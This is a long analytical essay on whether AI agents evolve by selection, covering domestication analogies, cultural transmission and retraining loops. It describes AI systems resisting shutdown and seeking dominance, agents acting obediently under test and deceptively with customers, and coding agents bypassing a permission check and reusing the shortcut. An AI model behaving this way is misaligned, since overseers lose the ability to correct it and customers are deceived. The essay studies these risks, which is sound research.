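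Godfrey-Smith compares populations by placing them in a Darwinian space, a graph with an axis for each feature that matters to selection. One axis, H, measures how faithfully offspring inherit their parents' traits. If H is too low, a population loses useful traits faster than it accumulates them. Another, C, measures how smoothly fitness changes as traits change. If C is low, small changes in traits have large and unpredictable effects on fitness, so a population can't improve step by step. A third, S, measures how much reproductive success depends on individuals' own traits. In a review of the book, Burian (2010) gives the example of twins, one of whom has many children while the other is killed by lightning before reproducing. When differences in reproductive success are mostly accidental like this, the population drifts.

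Burian lists eight such parameters. Six of them are easy to apply to AI agents:

| Dimension | Paradigm case | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of heredity (H) | High | Nearly perfect for weights, lower for prompts that people rewrite |
| Variation (V) | Plentiful | Very little among copies of one model, plenty among prompts |
| Continuity (C) | Small changes have small effects | Uneven, since one altered line in a prompt can ruin an agent |
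| Dependence on intrinsic features (S) | High | Lower where an agent spreads because it comes bundled with popular software |
| Competition over reproduction (α) | Strong | Strong where one agent replaces another, weak where new customers are plentiful |
| Reproductive specialisation (G) | High, as in animals with separate egg and sperm cells | High where a developer copies only a master version, lower where users copy prompts and memories from working agents |

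Boudry and Friederich discuss only some of these dimensions for AI, and the other entries follow from how people copy weights, prompts and memories. Boudry and Friederich also leave open where the variation will come from. Living cells make at most about one lasting copying error per ten billion base pairs of DNA, and those errors supply much of the variation in evolution. In AI, designers may introduce most of the changes on purpose.

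They also point out that animals inherit from one or two parents, so their family trees branch cleanly, whereas AI developers borrow from one another, so AI lineages mix. Evolution also proceeds mostly by small changes, while an engineer can replace half a system in a single release. In their view, natural selection has less influence as borrowing and redesign increase.

They consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. People can guide both which variants arise and which survive, and guiding survival matters more. Even if a company altered its prompts at random, a manager who always kept the most obedient agent would determine how the population evolved.

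This dimension owes more to the philosopher Daniel Dennett than to Burian, whose list doesn't include it. Dennett described how human culture becomes less Darwinian as people start to design things they once copied without much thought. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar argument, that Darwinian models of culture stop working once people combine many sources of information and rework them intelligently.

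A marginal position in Darwinian space limits which traits selection can build. An instinct for self-preservation might take thousands of generations of small improvements, and a population that engineers keep redesigning may never get that far. But exaggeration takes only one line in a prompt, so this limit doesn't rule it out. Copying between firms doesn't prevent it either, since a firm can copy a rival's misleading sales script as easily as an honest one. For simple traits like this, the argument has to rest on who selects the agents and what they reward.

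### Dogs, crops and airliners

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction. By this criterion, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly altered copies of itself that competed in the wild.

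Whoever controls reproduction can make gentleness an advantage. People have bred many kinds of dog for meekness and obedience. Owners often put down a dog that attacks someone, or at least don't breed from it, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer descendants. Fierce competition can speed this up. If a breeder breeds only from the gentlest five of a hundred dogs, gentleness will spread faster than if the breeder uses the gentlest fifty. A highly competitive market could speed up the spread of obedient AI in the same way, provided that customers choose agents for their obedience.

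But people have also bred fighting dogs, such as pit bulls, to be vicious towards other animals or towards people other than their guardian. Boudry and Friederich use these breeds to show that the result depends on what the breeder wants, and they warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction." An army could select AI systems for lethality without losing control of how they are copied.

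Dogs also show the problem with a very broad definition of selfishness. Hendrycks uses the word in a technical sense, for behaviour that spreads a system's own information. This would cover the genes of cocker spaniels, which could be said to manipulate breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears. Boudry and Friederich find such descriptions misleading because the breeders' taste already explains the ears, though they don't call them false. The descriptions also give no reason to think that a spaniel wants to dominate its owner.

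Boudry and Friederich use the history of aviation to answer the objection that competition would keep companies from breeding AI for safety. Hendrycks also acknowledges that competition made aviation safer. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures that the 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy generated, although early critics predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

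Boudry and Friederich attribute this to consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability laws, which made unsafe designs unprofitable. They admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and because its makers don't fully understand how it works. Persuasive AI also differs from air travel in who bears the risk. Airline passengers choose the product and are on board if the plane crashes, whereas a company that deploys a deceptive sales agent profits from the sales while its customers bear the loss.

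Müller and colleagues object that the domestication analogy assumes central control. They point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and they think the result looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that domestication has usually had many breeders. Thousands of people, often without any plan, produced the crop varieties and dog breeds of the Middle Ages. Boudry adds that different breeders want different things, which makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. But if most breeders want higher sales, their agents could still converge on the traits that achieve that.

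### When agents breed without supervision

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if advanced AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for processor time and money, selection would favour those best at surviving and getting resources. Such systems might seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off, which Boudry and Friederich call a grave danger to human societies. They use the biological term "going feral" for the escape from human control over reproduction, and accept that it could happen through an accident or a malicious person's plan.

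Domestication is reversible in animals. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feralisation, reports that domestication can make animals and plants worse at surviving in the wild, but that many have established themselves there anyway. The docility of today's AI systems might therefore handicap the first ones to escape without preventing their descendants from spreading.

Boudry doubts that this is close or that it would end in catastrophe. Computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades, and neither side has won for good. But Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

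Boudry and Friederich consider another way humans could lose control, in which advanced AI systems design their own successors. They argue that this wouldn't be blind selection either, since the systems would choose with foresight. That may be right, but the case for obedience depends on people doing the selecting, and an AI that chose its own successors might have no reason to select for obedience to humans.

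### What breeders want and what they reward

Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people change a breed without meaning to. According to *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection"*, a study of Darwin's work, he thought unconscious selection had played a fundamental part in domestication. Unconscious selection is also common in a market for AI agents. For example, a shop owner who replaces the agent with the lowest monthly sales is selecting among agents in this way, and may do so without having read any of their conversations.

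Such an owner rewards sales and so selects for whatever behavior produces them. The owner may sincerely want an honest agent, but this affects the population only if it influences which agents the owner keeps. Rewarding low cost can have the same effect, as it did when Pilgrim and colleagues ran a market that charged agents for length.

Flattery is a harder case for Boudry and Friederich, because a flattering agent can be perfectly obedient. Boudry writes that companies, regulators and consumers push AI systems to be helpful and cooperative, to the point of being annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic. This is evidence that human selection can produce docile systems, but also that a docile system can be dishonest, since a sycophantic assistant tells people what they would like to hear. People may reward an assistant for agreeing with them without wanting it to mislead them.

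Müller and colleagues go further and say that selection continues after a developer releases a system. A developer might select for docility, while a social media platform using the system selects for content that holds people's attention, and criminals select for the ability to attack computers. Boudry accepts this but denies that it is blind evolution, attributing the harm to people who want profits, as when tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive.

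That reply preserves the distinction between breeding and wild evolution but loses much of the reassurance. A smoker gains little from knowing that a company, rather than natural selection, made cigarettes addictive. The fighting dogs are a better comparison here than the obedient ones, because a sales agent that deceives customers but never disobeys its owner resembles a dog that is gentle with its guardian and vicious to everyone else. When humans control copying, selection favours agents that obey whoever controls it, which is usually not the customer.

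Another objection is that AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people and get away from them. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders, by contrast, selected plants and animals for traits that didn't affect human control (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, 2026). Producing richer milk, for example, doesn't help a cow escape.

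Boudry answers that decades of selection have made chess programs far stronger than any grandmaster without making them harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program can act only on a chessboard, while an agent that can write software and negotiate could use both skills against its owner. The example does support a narrower point, that greater ability needn't bring a wish to dominate. Müller and colleagues can accept that and still worry that a capable agent that does want to dominate, for whatever reason, will be harder to stop.

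### What a breeder can see

Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, and that short tests will miss rare disasters. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry calls this "probably true, and not without risk", but replies that dog breeders were in the same position, selecting for looks and behaviour for millennia without knowing any genetics. *The Selfish Machine?* had already conceded that opaque AI would put engineers back in this position, and illustrated the risk with some potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

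Even a weak test selects against a flaw, so the question is whether something else about the flawed agents outweighs it. Suppose a breeder gives every agent a 1,000-task test each round and discards any that causes a disaster. A type that causes one disaster in 10,000 tasks passes about 90.5% of the time. If the breeder also likes this type for its usefulness, and makes $u$ copies of each one that passes for every copy of a safe agent, the flawed type spreads when

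$$0.905 \times u > 1$$

So $u$ must be above about 1.105, and a flaw that comes with an 11% advantage in usefulness would spread despite the test. With a test of 10,000 tasks, only 37% of the flawed agents would pass, and they would need to be about 2.7 times as attractive to the breeder to spread.

Breeders can also learn from what happens after the test. An owner may put down a dog that bites a visitor, however well it behaved as a puppy, and a firm can withdraw an agent after its first public disaster. This supports Boudry's argument when failures are visible and recoverable. The support is much weaker if the first failure does irreversible damage or if nobody traces the damage to the agent.

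An intelligent agent might also hide its flaws on purpose. If it understood what its breeders were looking for, it could act obediently until they had copied it. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but say that the objection assumes the selfishness it is supposed to explain. For natural selection to produce the deception, it would have to build up over many generations without the designers managing to select against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

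The Avida programs that evolved to pass Charles Ofria's tests are a partial counterexample, because they had no motives to hide. But they copied themselves outside the test, which a domesticated agent can't do. The commercial equivalent would be an agent that is candid when its developer tests it and misleading when it sells to customers. If customers' purchases determined which agents got copied, this agent would pass the tests and be copied without having planned anything.

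Boudry doubts that current language models deceive anyone in the biological sense, because a deployed model's propagation doesn't depend on whether its deception succeeds. In Boudry's view, models produce deceptive text because they learned from text that people wrote. The point about propagation may hold for a model's weights, but a company may copy a sales prompt because it sells well. If it sells well because of lying, the prompt's propagation does depend on successful deception.

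When a laboratory finds deception, Boudry says, it retrains the model and selects against the behaviour in later releases. How much this achieves depends on what the tests miss. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 80 are honest, 15 deceive in ways that tests detect and 5 deceive in ways that tests don't. Discarding the 15 lowers the deceptive share from 20% to just under 6%. That is a large improvement, but the tests can't detect any of the deceptive models that remain. Their share will stay the same if the developer copies every remaining model equally and the deceptive ones have no other advantage, but it will grow if customers prefer them.

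### Predictions about persuasion and resources

If Boudry and Friederich are right, agents will become more persuasive where the people who control copying reward sales, votes or attention. Whether agents also become more deceptive should depend on whether those people reward or punish deception. If an owner can detect most of the agents that mislead customers and starts to discard them, deception should decline even if competition is as fierce as before. Agents that deceive the owner should do worse than agents that deceive strangers, because the owner has more reason to remove them.

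Similarly, agents that take more money or computing power than their owners allow should leave fewer copies, if the owners notice. Agents that gather resources for their owners may spread, as fighting dogs did. A general drive to accumulate resources regardless of what the owner wants should appear only after many generations of unsupervised copying.

Boudry and Friederich could make these predictions impossible to refute by treating every result as something a breeder must have wanted. They could say that people had selected for honesty if agents turned out honest, or for profit if agents turned out deceptive. For a fair test, an experimenter therefore has to state the selection rule in advance. The experimenter could give selectors the information that real owners have, instruct them to keep honest and restrained agents, and compare the result with a neutral condition. If deception or hoarding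 repeatedly rose more than in the neutral condition, human control would be weaker than Boudry and Friederich suppose.

The evidence against them would be even stronger if the same self-protective or resource-hungry behaviour evolved in markets whose owners wanted quite different things, since Boudry expects varied breeders to produce varied agents. It would also count against them if each generation of agents hid a little more from its developers than the last and repeated retraining failed to reverse the trend, because they consider such a build-up unsupported. A single deceptive model wouldn't settle the matter, because it could have learned to deceive from its training text before anyone selected it.

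## The case that harmful traits spread without selfish agents

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI selfish, and Boudry and Friederich expect human control to prevent that. Ramsey and Tao agree with Hendrycks that evolving AI is dangerous, but they deny that selfishness is the source of the danger in *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2026). If they are right, Boudry and Friederich's argument that AI won't become selfish doesn't show that it will be safe.

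Suppose, for example, that shop owners copy whichever sales prompt sold the most, and that their agents follow instructions, don't resist replacement and take nothing beyond what their tasks need. If the best-selling prompt hurries customers or leaves out a product's faults, it still spreads. This harms the customers, even though the owners never lost control of the copying and no agent tried to gain anything.

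### Harm from obedient agents

Lecture slides by Hendrycks (2024) group self-preservation, deception and power-seeking together as traits that help information propagate. In the shop example, however, a misleading sentence can spread through a thousand prompts while none of the agents using it protects itself or seeks power. A developer who tested these agents for selfishness, for example by giving them a chance to avoid being switched off, would find no problem. To find the harm, the developer would have to check whether what customers believed when they bought the product was true.

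Part of the disagreement with Hendrycks is over the word "selfish". The misleading sentence in the shop example would count as selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense, because it spreads at the customers' expense. But a sentence can't take control away from people, which is the next step in Hendrycks's argument, and the harm to customers doesn't depend on that step.

The disagreement with Boudry and Friederich is partly about where to put the blame. Boudry blames the makers of addictive cigarettes, which makes sense when someone at the company knows what the product does. But a shop owner who looks only at sales figures may select for a harmful trait that nobody wanted.

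Obedience can itself be the harmful trait. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that human selection makes AI sycophantic rather than domineering, but warns that a chatbot may confirm the beliefs of someone who is losing touch with reality. According to the paper, chatbots have already done this, and some of those people became paranoid or psychotic or killed themselves. Such cases are good evidence that an AI can do serious harm without being selfish, but weaker evidence about selection among agents, because a model could have become sycophantic during training, before any customer chose it over a rival.

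Obedient agents may do harm that the people in control don't bother to look for. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives one reason, using a mathematical model in which AI systems reproduce at different rates depending partly on how humans respond to them. Humans can favour the systems that benefit them, but only if they spend effort telling these apart from the rest. When everyone shares the benefit of that effort equally, selection favours the humans who leave it to others.

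For example, suppose that checking a sales agent's claims and reporting the false ones takes a customer an hour and saves each of 1,000 customers one minute. The check saves nearly 17 hours in total, but the person who does it gets back only one minute. Each customer would be better off if somebody else did it, so perhaps nobody will. Lo and Zhao find that a private reward for checking helps only if enough people already check. Below that number, checking disappears, and so does the beneficial behaviour it supported. The harmful systems in their model put everything into replicating themselves, so they are selfish in Hendrycks's sense. But customers have the same lack of incentive to check when the agents are obedient and only their sales talk is misleading.

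Human checking can also go wrong. In the same model, penalties for bad behaviour work only within a range, because weak ones don't deter it and strong ones can make seeming well behaved more advantageous for a system than behaving well. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, proposes that people use objective criteria rather than their own judgment to decide which AI lineages to amplify. This is practical for an agent that writes software, since a computer can test whether the software works. It is much harder for an agent that writes advertisements, because an advertisement's success is itself a matter of human judgment.

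### Why some messages get copied

It is easier to see how harm can spread without anyone seeking it if we follow the messages rather than the agents. Robert Boyd, an anthropologist, and Peter Richerson, an ecologist, supplied much of the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They treated culture as a system of inheritance with its own rules. People take ideas from friends, teachers and strangers as well as parents, and they are selective about which ideas they adopt. Boyd and Richerson called these patterns of choice "biases" and showed that they can change a culture much as selection does. These biases can spread an idea even if it harms the people who adopt it.

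One kind of bias depends on the content being passed on. *Emotional Selection in Memes* (Heath, Bell and Sternberg, 2001) tested this with milder and more disgusting versions of the same urban legends. In one story, a man finds a dead rat in his drink, either before he tastes it or after he has swallowed pieces of it. People were more willing to pass on the more disgusting versions, although the added disgust made the stories no more accurate or useful.

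False content may have a similar advantage. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The Spread of True and False News Online*, followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter that fact-checkers had judged true or false. Users were about 70% more likely to share the false ones, which also tended to be more novel. Automated accounts spread true and false stories about equally, so human sharing explained the difference. Stories that attract fact-checkers are an unusual sample, and most of what AI agents write isn't news. But sales agents and political chatbots write for the same human readers, and if novelty gets their text shared, inventing facts is an easy way to make it novel.

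Another kind of bias depends on who already uses an idea. Copying successful people is sensible when it's unclear what made them successful, but it also means copying habits that had nothing to do with their success. Boyd and Richerson argued that this can run out of control, citing the giant yams of the Pacific island of Ponape (now Pohnpei). Islanders admired men who brought large yams to feasts, so other men imitated them and grew still larger ones, until the yams were far bigger than anybody needed for food.

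Prompts are easy to copy in this indiscriminate way. Imagine a furniture shop that outsells its rivals because its prices are lower. Its agent's prompt also includes an instruction to tell every customer that only two items are left. Fifty rivals who copy the whole prompt will copy this false claim too, even if it has never increased sales. The claim is a correlated trait, linked to success only because the shop that used it had low prices. Comparing sales with and without the claim would reveal this, but few shops have enough customers to run that test.

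### What repeated retelling does to a text

Boyd and Richerson's biases concern which version of a message people choose. The anthropologist Dan Sperber thought changes in retelling mattered more. In *Explaining Culture* (1996), he pointed out that people rarely copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they remember and what makes sense to them, which tends to change it in predictable ways. Sperber imagined an incompetent storyteller who has the hunter rescue Little Red Riding Hood from the wolf's belly but forgets the grandmother. Listeners would probably put the grandmother back when retelling the story, even if they had never heard the full version, because it feels incomplete without her.

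Sperber used the term "attractor" for a form that retellings tend towards. Attraction is a kind of mutation bias, since it changes messages in a consistent direction regardless of how well they spread. Suppose a language model has a 10% chance of making a sober product description boastful each time it rewrites one, and a 2% chance of making a boastful one sober. If every description starts out sober and all of them are copied equally often, 60% will be boastful after ten rewrites. The share levels off at 83%, where the two kinds of change balance, and it would reach the same level if every description had started out boastful.

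A model that tends to write cautious, bland text would move the market in the opposite direction. Experiments in which language models retell one another's texts show shifts of this kind. Sperber's account also explains why a harmful message can be hard to remove. If a shop deletes the boast from its prompt and asks the same model to polish the result, the model may put the boast back.

### Manipulation and resistance

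Audiences can change as well. In *Animal Signals: Mind-Reading and Manipulation* (1984), the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins compared animal signals to advertising and described a signal as a way for one animal to use another's muscles. An anglerfish dangles a lure that looks like a worm, and a smaller fish swims towards it and gets eaten. The smaller fish's response is reasonable, because most things that look like worms are food. But fish that are a little harder to fool leave more descendants, so selection also favours what Krebs and Dawkins called sales-resistance. Signallers then have to become more persuasive to have the same effect.

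When signallers and receivers want different things, the race between them produces loud, repetitive and exaggerated displays. When they want the same thing, receivers benefit from paying attention and signallers save energy, so signals shrink to what Krebs and Dawkins called conspiratorial whispers. Similarly, an agent that reports a broken server to its own firm's engineers can be brief, whereas one that competes with fifty others to sell insurance to strangers has a reason to exaggerate. Persuasion should therefore escalate in some markets but not in others that are equally competitive.

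A persuasion race is hard to see in sales figures. If agents become twice as persuasive while customers become half as easy to persuade, sales may stay level for years even as the messages grow more aggressive. An experimenter who tests successive generations of agents on the same simulated audience will see the messages change, but will overestimate how well they would work on real customers, who have had time to adapt.

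Resistance can stop a deceptive trait from spreading. Suppose agents often tell customers that a product will cut their heating bills. A customer who believes a true claim gains $20, and one who believes a false claim loses $60. If $h$ is the share of such claims that are true, believing them pays on average only when

$$20h > 60(1-h)$$

which means when $h$ is above 75%. In the population where 10% of sales agents exaggerated and left 1.2 copies for every copy that a truthful agent left, the exaggerators would pass 25% in round 7. Customers who kept track would then stop believing the claim, and exaggerating would no longer bring any advantage.

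The truthful agents lose too, however. At that point they still make over 70% of the claims, and each customer who ignores a truthful claim misses out on $20. No agent intended this harm, and a count of deceived customers would not include it. The harm also gives truthful sellers a reason to look for something exaggerators can't easily imitate, such as a refund guarantee.

Customers may not keep track, though. Dawkins noted that prey evolve little resistance to an enemy they rarely meet, and most people buy a heating system only a few times in their lives. Sellers also have more at stake. Dawkins and Krebs observed in 1979 that a rabbit runs faster than a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A seller whose whole income depends on persuading people will put more effort into it than a customer puts into resisting one sales pitch. And a firm can revise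 its prompts every week, much faster than most people change their habits of trust. Customers could use AI agents of their own to check claims, but sellers would then keep whatever text persuades those agents.

### Retraining on what people keep

The copying described so far happens outside the model. Copying can also happen through the weights, if developers train new models on text or images that earlier models produced and people chose to keep. Ferbach and colleagues (2024) worked out the long-run effects of such a loop in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. For example, some image generators show users four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge and perhaps post online, and the posted pictures end up in the training data for later models.

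In the mathematical version, the model produces $K$ outputs at random and a person keeps one. Each output $x$ has an appeal $w(x)$, and the chance that the person keeps it is its appeal divided by the total appeal of all $K$. (Ferbach and colleagues write appeal as $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a reward.) The developer then trains the next model to reproduce the distribution of the outputs that people kept. If $K$ is very large, the probability that the model produces $x$ changes from $p_t(x)$ to

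$$p_{t+1}(x) = \frac{p_t(x)\, w(x)}{\mathrm{E}_t[w]}$$

where $\mathrm{E}_t[w]$ is the average appeal of the current model's outputs. This is the replicator equation, with outputs in place of types and appeal in place of fitness. It applies even though there is only one model at any time and no agent competes with another, because the outputs are what people keep or drop.

For any $K$ of two or more, average appeal rises by at least a certain amount each round:

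$$\mathrm{E}_{t+1}[w] \;\ge\; \mathrm{E}_t[w] + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(w)}{w_*}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}_t(w)$ is the variance of appeal among the current outputs and $w_*$ is the highest appeal that any output can have. As long as outputs differ in appeal, the average appeal rises. The theorem is that the average converges to $w_*$ and the variance to zero, so the model ends up producing only outputs of the highest appeal. Filtering the data is enough to cause this, even if the developers don't measure what people like or train the model to pursue it.

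The proof depends on several assumptions. Appeal has an upper limit, and the first model produces outputs at or arbitrarily close to that limit, if only rarely. Everyone has the same tastes, which never change. Each new model learns the filtered distribution perfectly, and in the basic version it trains on nothing else.

Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are in a certain style, such as warm, flattering reassurance, and this style is twice as appealing as everything else. If people choose from a very large number of outputs, the odds of the style double each round. They start at 1 to 99 and reach 128 to 99 after seven rounds, when the style makes up more than half of all output. If people choose from only two outputs, they often see two ordinary ones and have to keep one, so the style spreads more slowly.

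| Rounds | Share of the style, choosing among very many outputs | Share of the style, choosing between two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 56% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 91% | 16% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 55% |

Selecting for a flattering style can also spread harm. If 30% of the flattering outputs contain a false statement, compared with 10% of the others, the share of all outputs with a false statement rises from 10.2% to 21% after seven rounds of choosing among a very large number of outputs. Nobody in this example prefers false statements, and the increase would be the same if people disliked falsehood but couldn't recognise it.

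The table also shows that more choice makes the loop faster. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds a related effect in agents that write several versions of themselves and keep the best. In the most favourable case, the gain in speed from trying $n$ versions grows roughly as $2 \log n$, so trying 100 gives about twice the gain of trying 10. If the agent judges its versions by the wrong standard, a wider search only leads it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. This would happen to an agent that tests 100 advertisements and keeps the one with the most clicks when its owner wants satisfied customers. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection can eventually correct the error because it acts on real outcomes, but the correction may be slow.

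### What can stop the loop

The theorem applies to accurate answers as well as inaccurate ones. If readers could recognise accurate answers and kept them twice as often as inaccurate ones, accuracy would spread from 1% to a majority in the same seven rounds. The outcome depends on what appeals to people, and that varies by setting. Someone who asks an agent to fix a program finds out within minutes whether it worked, while someone who asks for reassurance about an investment may not find out for years whether the reassurance was justified. Experiments that make language models compete for buyers, voters and readers can test which traits each audience favours.

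New human writing dilutes the loop. Let $h$ be the share of each round's training data that comes from people, and suppose that 1% of what people write is in the favoured style. With choice among very many outputs, the style's share $a$ then becomes

$$a' = 0.01\,h + (1-h)\,\frac{2a}{1+a}$$

in the next round. If people supply a fifth of the data, the style levels off at 61%. If they supply half, it levels off at 7%, and at 60% it never gets past 3%. The change is steep because a rare style that doubles in the filtered part of the data only breaks even when that part is half of the total.

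This protection depends on people continuing to write as they did before, which they may not do if Boyd and Richerson are right about imitation. Suppose people still supply half the data but pick up the flattering style as fast as the model does. The style then first makes up more than half of all output in round 12 instead of round 7, so the human data only delays its spread. Developers could use writing from before language models became common, but it would gradually go out of date.

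Tests on small models support both halves of the theory. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), researchers repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own filtered pictures, and it produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred of ten classes. Adding real photographs moved its output back towards the real mixture of classes. But when the researchers had an attacker tamper with the filtering choices, a limited amount of real data wasn't enough to protect the model. A company that wanted a public model to favour its products might therefore do better to tamper with those choices than to write propaganda.

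*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) drops the assumption that users' preferences are fixed and lets those preferences and the model change each other. This alters where the loop settles and adds the risk that preferences drift. For instance, readers who see mostly flattering answers may come to find plain ones rude and then keep even fewer of them. On Krebs and Dawkins's account, readers would instead grow tired of flattery and start to discount it. As a remedy, the paper proposes carefully choosing which reference data to mix in and how much, and it tests this on image generators and on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019.

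Finally, the loop can run out of variety. Filtering only changes how common the existing outputs are, so a manipulative technique that the first model never produces can't spread, however well it would work. Rare techniques can also disappear by chance. If a developer trains on only 100 outputs, there is a 37% chance that a style making up 1% of them won't appear in the sample, and the next model may then never produce it. The theorem doesn't cover this drift because it assumes perfect learning. In a real market, new variants keep arriving from people who rewrite prompts and from models asked to try something different, so variety may last much longer than in a closed loop.

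## Whether AI agents are already copied and selected

Hendrycks thinks competition among AI companies already amounts to natural selection. Müller and colleagues say only that AI development is getting close to uncontrolled evolution, and Boudry thinks it is still far away. Part of this disagreement is about checkable facts: what people and programs copy today, how much the copies differ, and who decides which copies last.

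### Models

Developers and customers do select among models, but a few companies make the leading ones and replace them every few months, so there are only a handful of rounds of selection a year. With so few variants, one business decision can affect which model becomes widely used more than any of the models' traits do.

Customers sometimes change such a decision. When OpenAI retired the model GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users grieved as they would for a friend. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, recounts that they campaigned for its return and that the company restored it within days. People's attachment to a model can therefore help it survive, but later models inherit GPT-4o's appeal only if developers build it in or train on text that GPT-4o wrote.

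Models with public weights vary much more. Anyone can train one further (a fine-tune), attach a small set of extra weights (an adapter) or combine the weights of two models (a merge). Rana and Singh endorse Müller and colleagues' proposal to treat all three as genetic material. The comparison fits because a merged model inherits from two parents, and thousands of hobbyists and firms choose which variants to build on. Training a variant can take days, though.

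### Prompts and agent set-ups

Programs already evolve prompts. In a typical set-up, a language model rewrites a system prompt in several ways, a program scores each version on a set of tasks, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. If the test takes an hour, the program can complete 24 rounds in a day, while a shop that judges its sales agent by monthly sales completes 12 in a year.

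The Darwin Gödel Machine applies the same idea to a whole agent. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one and has a language model modify its code. It then tests whether the new version works and can do something new. Boudry explains that an agent's chance of being picked depends largely on its scores on two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. Agents that get better at coding also get better at modifying agents, so the process can improve how it produces new versions.

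This system meets all of Lewontin's conditions, and nobody in the debate denies it. Müller and colleagues see it as moving gradually towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry replies that it is still breeding, because people chose the benchmarks and none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He is right that people set the standard, but they may not examine every agent that meets it, and the agents can inherit anything that the benchmark doesn't penalise.

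*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two coding agents both find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for finishing the task, and uses it again in later work. If a developer trains a model on that work, the model may learn the shortcut too. An evaluator that scores only task completion will keep selecting the unsafe version, but one that also checks permissions can reject it before any later agent or model inherits it.

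An agent can rewrite itself without being part of an evolving population. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, in which one agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during a continuous run. This is individual adaptation, since nobody copies or drops agents.

### Shared skills and memories

The best public record of copying comes from skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that people publish for others' agents to load. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and by 2026 public collections held more than two million skills.

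Authors change agent skills quickly. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, traced the edit histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Of successive edits, 83.1% came within a week of each other. Most skills then stopped changing much, and 58.5% had fewer than five edits after their creation. The sample left out skills with three or fewer recorded versions, so skills in general probably change less than those in the study.

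Copying is also common. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, compared 137,470 skills and found that 66.8% closely resembled at least one other. In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills had different authors. Only 14.6% of the skills were exact duplicates, and 97% of the pairs with the same name differed in some way. This pattern would be expected from heredity with variation. Some accounts republish other people's skills in bulk, but leaving out the ten largest accounts only lowered the share of skills with a close match from 66.8% to 56.1%.

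Similarity doesn't prove descent, however. If two strangers ask the same language model to write a skill for making spreadsheets, they may get similar files without either having seen the other's. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their matches may include such cases. Some pairs do have a documented history. In one, a second author reorganised the first author's skill into 24 smaller files and left the first author's name in place.

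Selection is harder to demonstrate. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, studied ClawHub, the public registry of skills for an open-source agent called OpenClaw. The registry grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in 91 days in the spring of 2026, and the most popular tenth of skills received 46.93% of all downloads. This concentration could arise without selection on any trait. If new users download what earlier users downloaded, a few skills will pull far ahead by luck even if all are equally good.

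Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven features, including downloads, user stars and the number of files, predicted which skills would still be on the registry later. None did so reliably once they controlled for when the skills were created, and the association with downloads reversed. The follow-up lasted only about three weeks, so it could have missed slower selection. But Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that weaker versions can persist. In 67% of cases where several skills shared a name, a less complete version was still available alongside a more complete one, judged by length, code and instructions.

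A tool's description clearly affects how much the tool gets used, since agents often choose tools by reading short descriptions. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports that some edits to a description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often, even though the tool itself was no better. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) warns that a registry may become uninformative if nobody can verify its descriptions.

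Skill authors already write with agents in mind. Among the frequently edited skills that Huang and colleagues examined in detail, 9.38% of changes were meant to make agents find or load a skill more readily. One author added keywords about visualisation so that agents would use a design skill for more requests. This complicates the idea that people are the breeders, because an agent's owner could overrule its choice between two tools but may never learn that it made one.

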